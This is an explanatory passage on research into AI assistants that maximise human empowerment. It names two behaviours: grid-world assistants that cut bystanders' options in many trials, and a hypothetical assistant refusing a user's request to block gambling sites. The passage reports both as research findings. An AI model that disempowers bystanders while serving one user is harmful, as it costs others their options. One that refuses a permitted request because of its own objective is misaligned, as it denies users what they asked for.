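An assistant that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. For example, an assistant that keeps reserving meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for everyone else to meet. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in grids with a user, a bystander and movable boxes. In 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

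The harm depended strongly on the assistant's training objective, and more capable assistants did not always cause more harm. A better objective might therefore avoid much of it. The simulated bystanders did not adapt to the assistant, but real people might find ways around it or complain.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that covers everyone affected and can give extra weight to the people with the least power. The objective favours a "large but not overwhelming" number of options, to allow for the limits of human decision-making. According to the paper, it also seems to create some less desirable incentives.

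People also do not always want more options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes this as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, because pursuing one goal can limit a person's ability to pursue others. Someone who asks an assistant to block gambling websites wants fewer options, and an assistant that only maximised their empowerment would have a reason to refuse. To help, it would have to give weight to the request, which is evidence of what the person wants and is not captured by empowerment.
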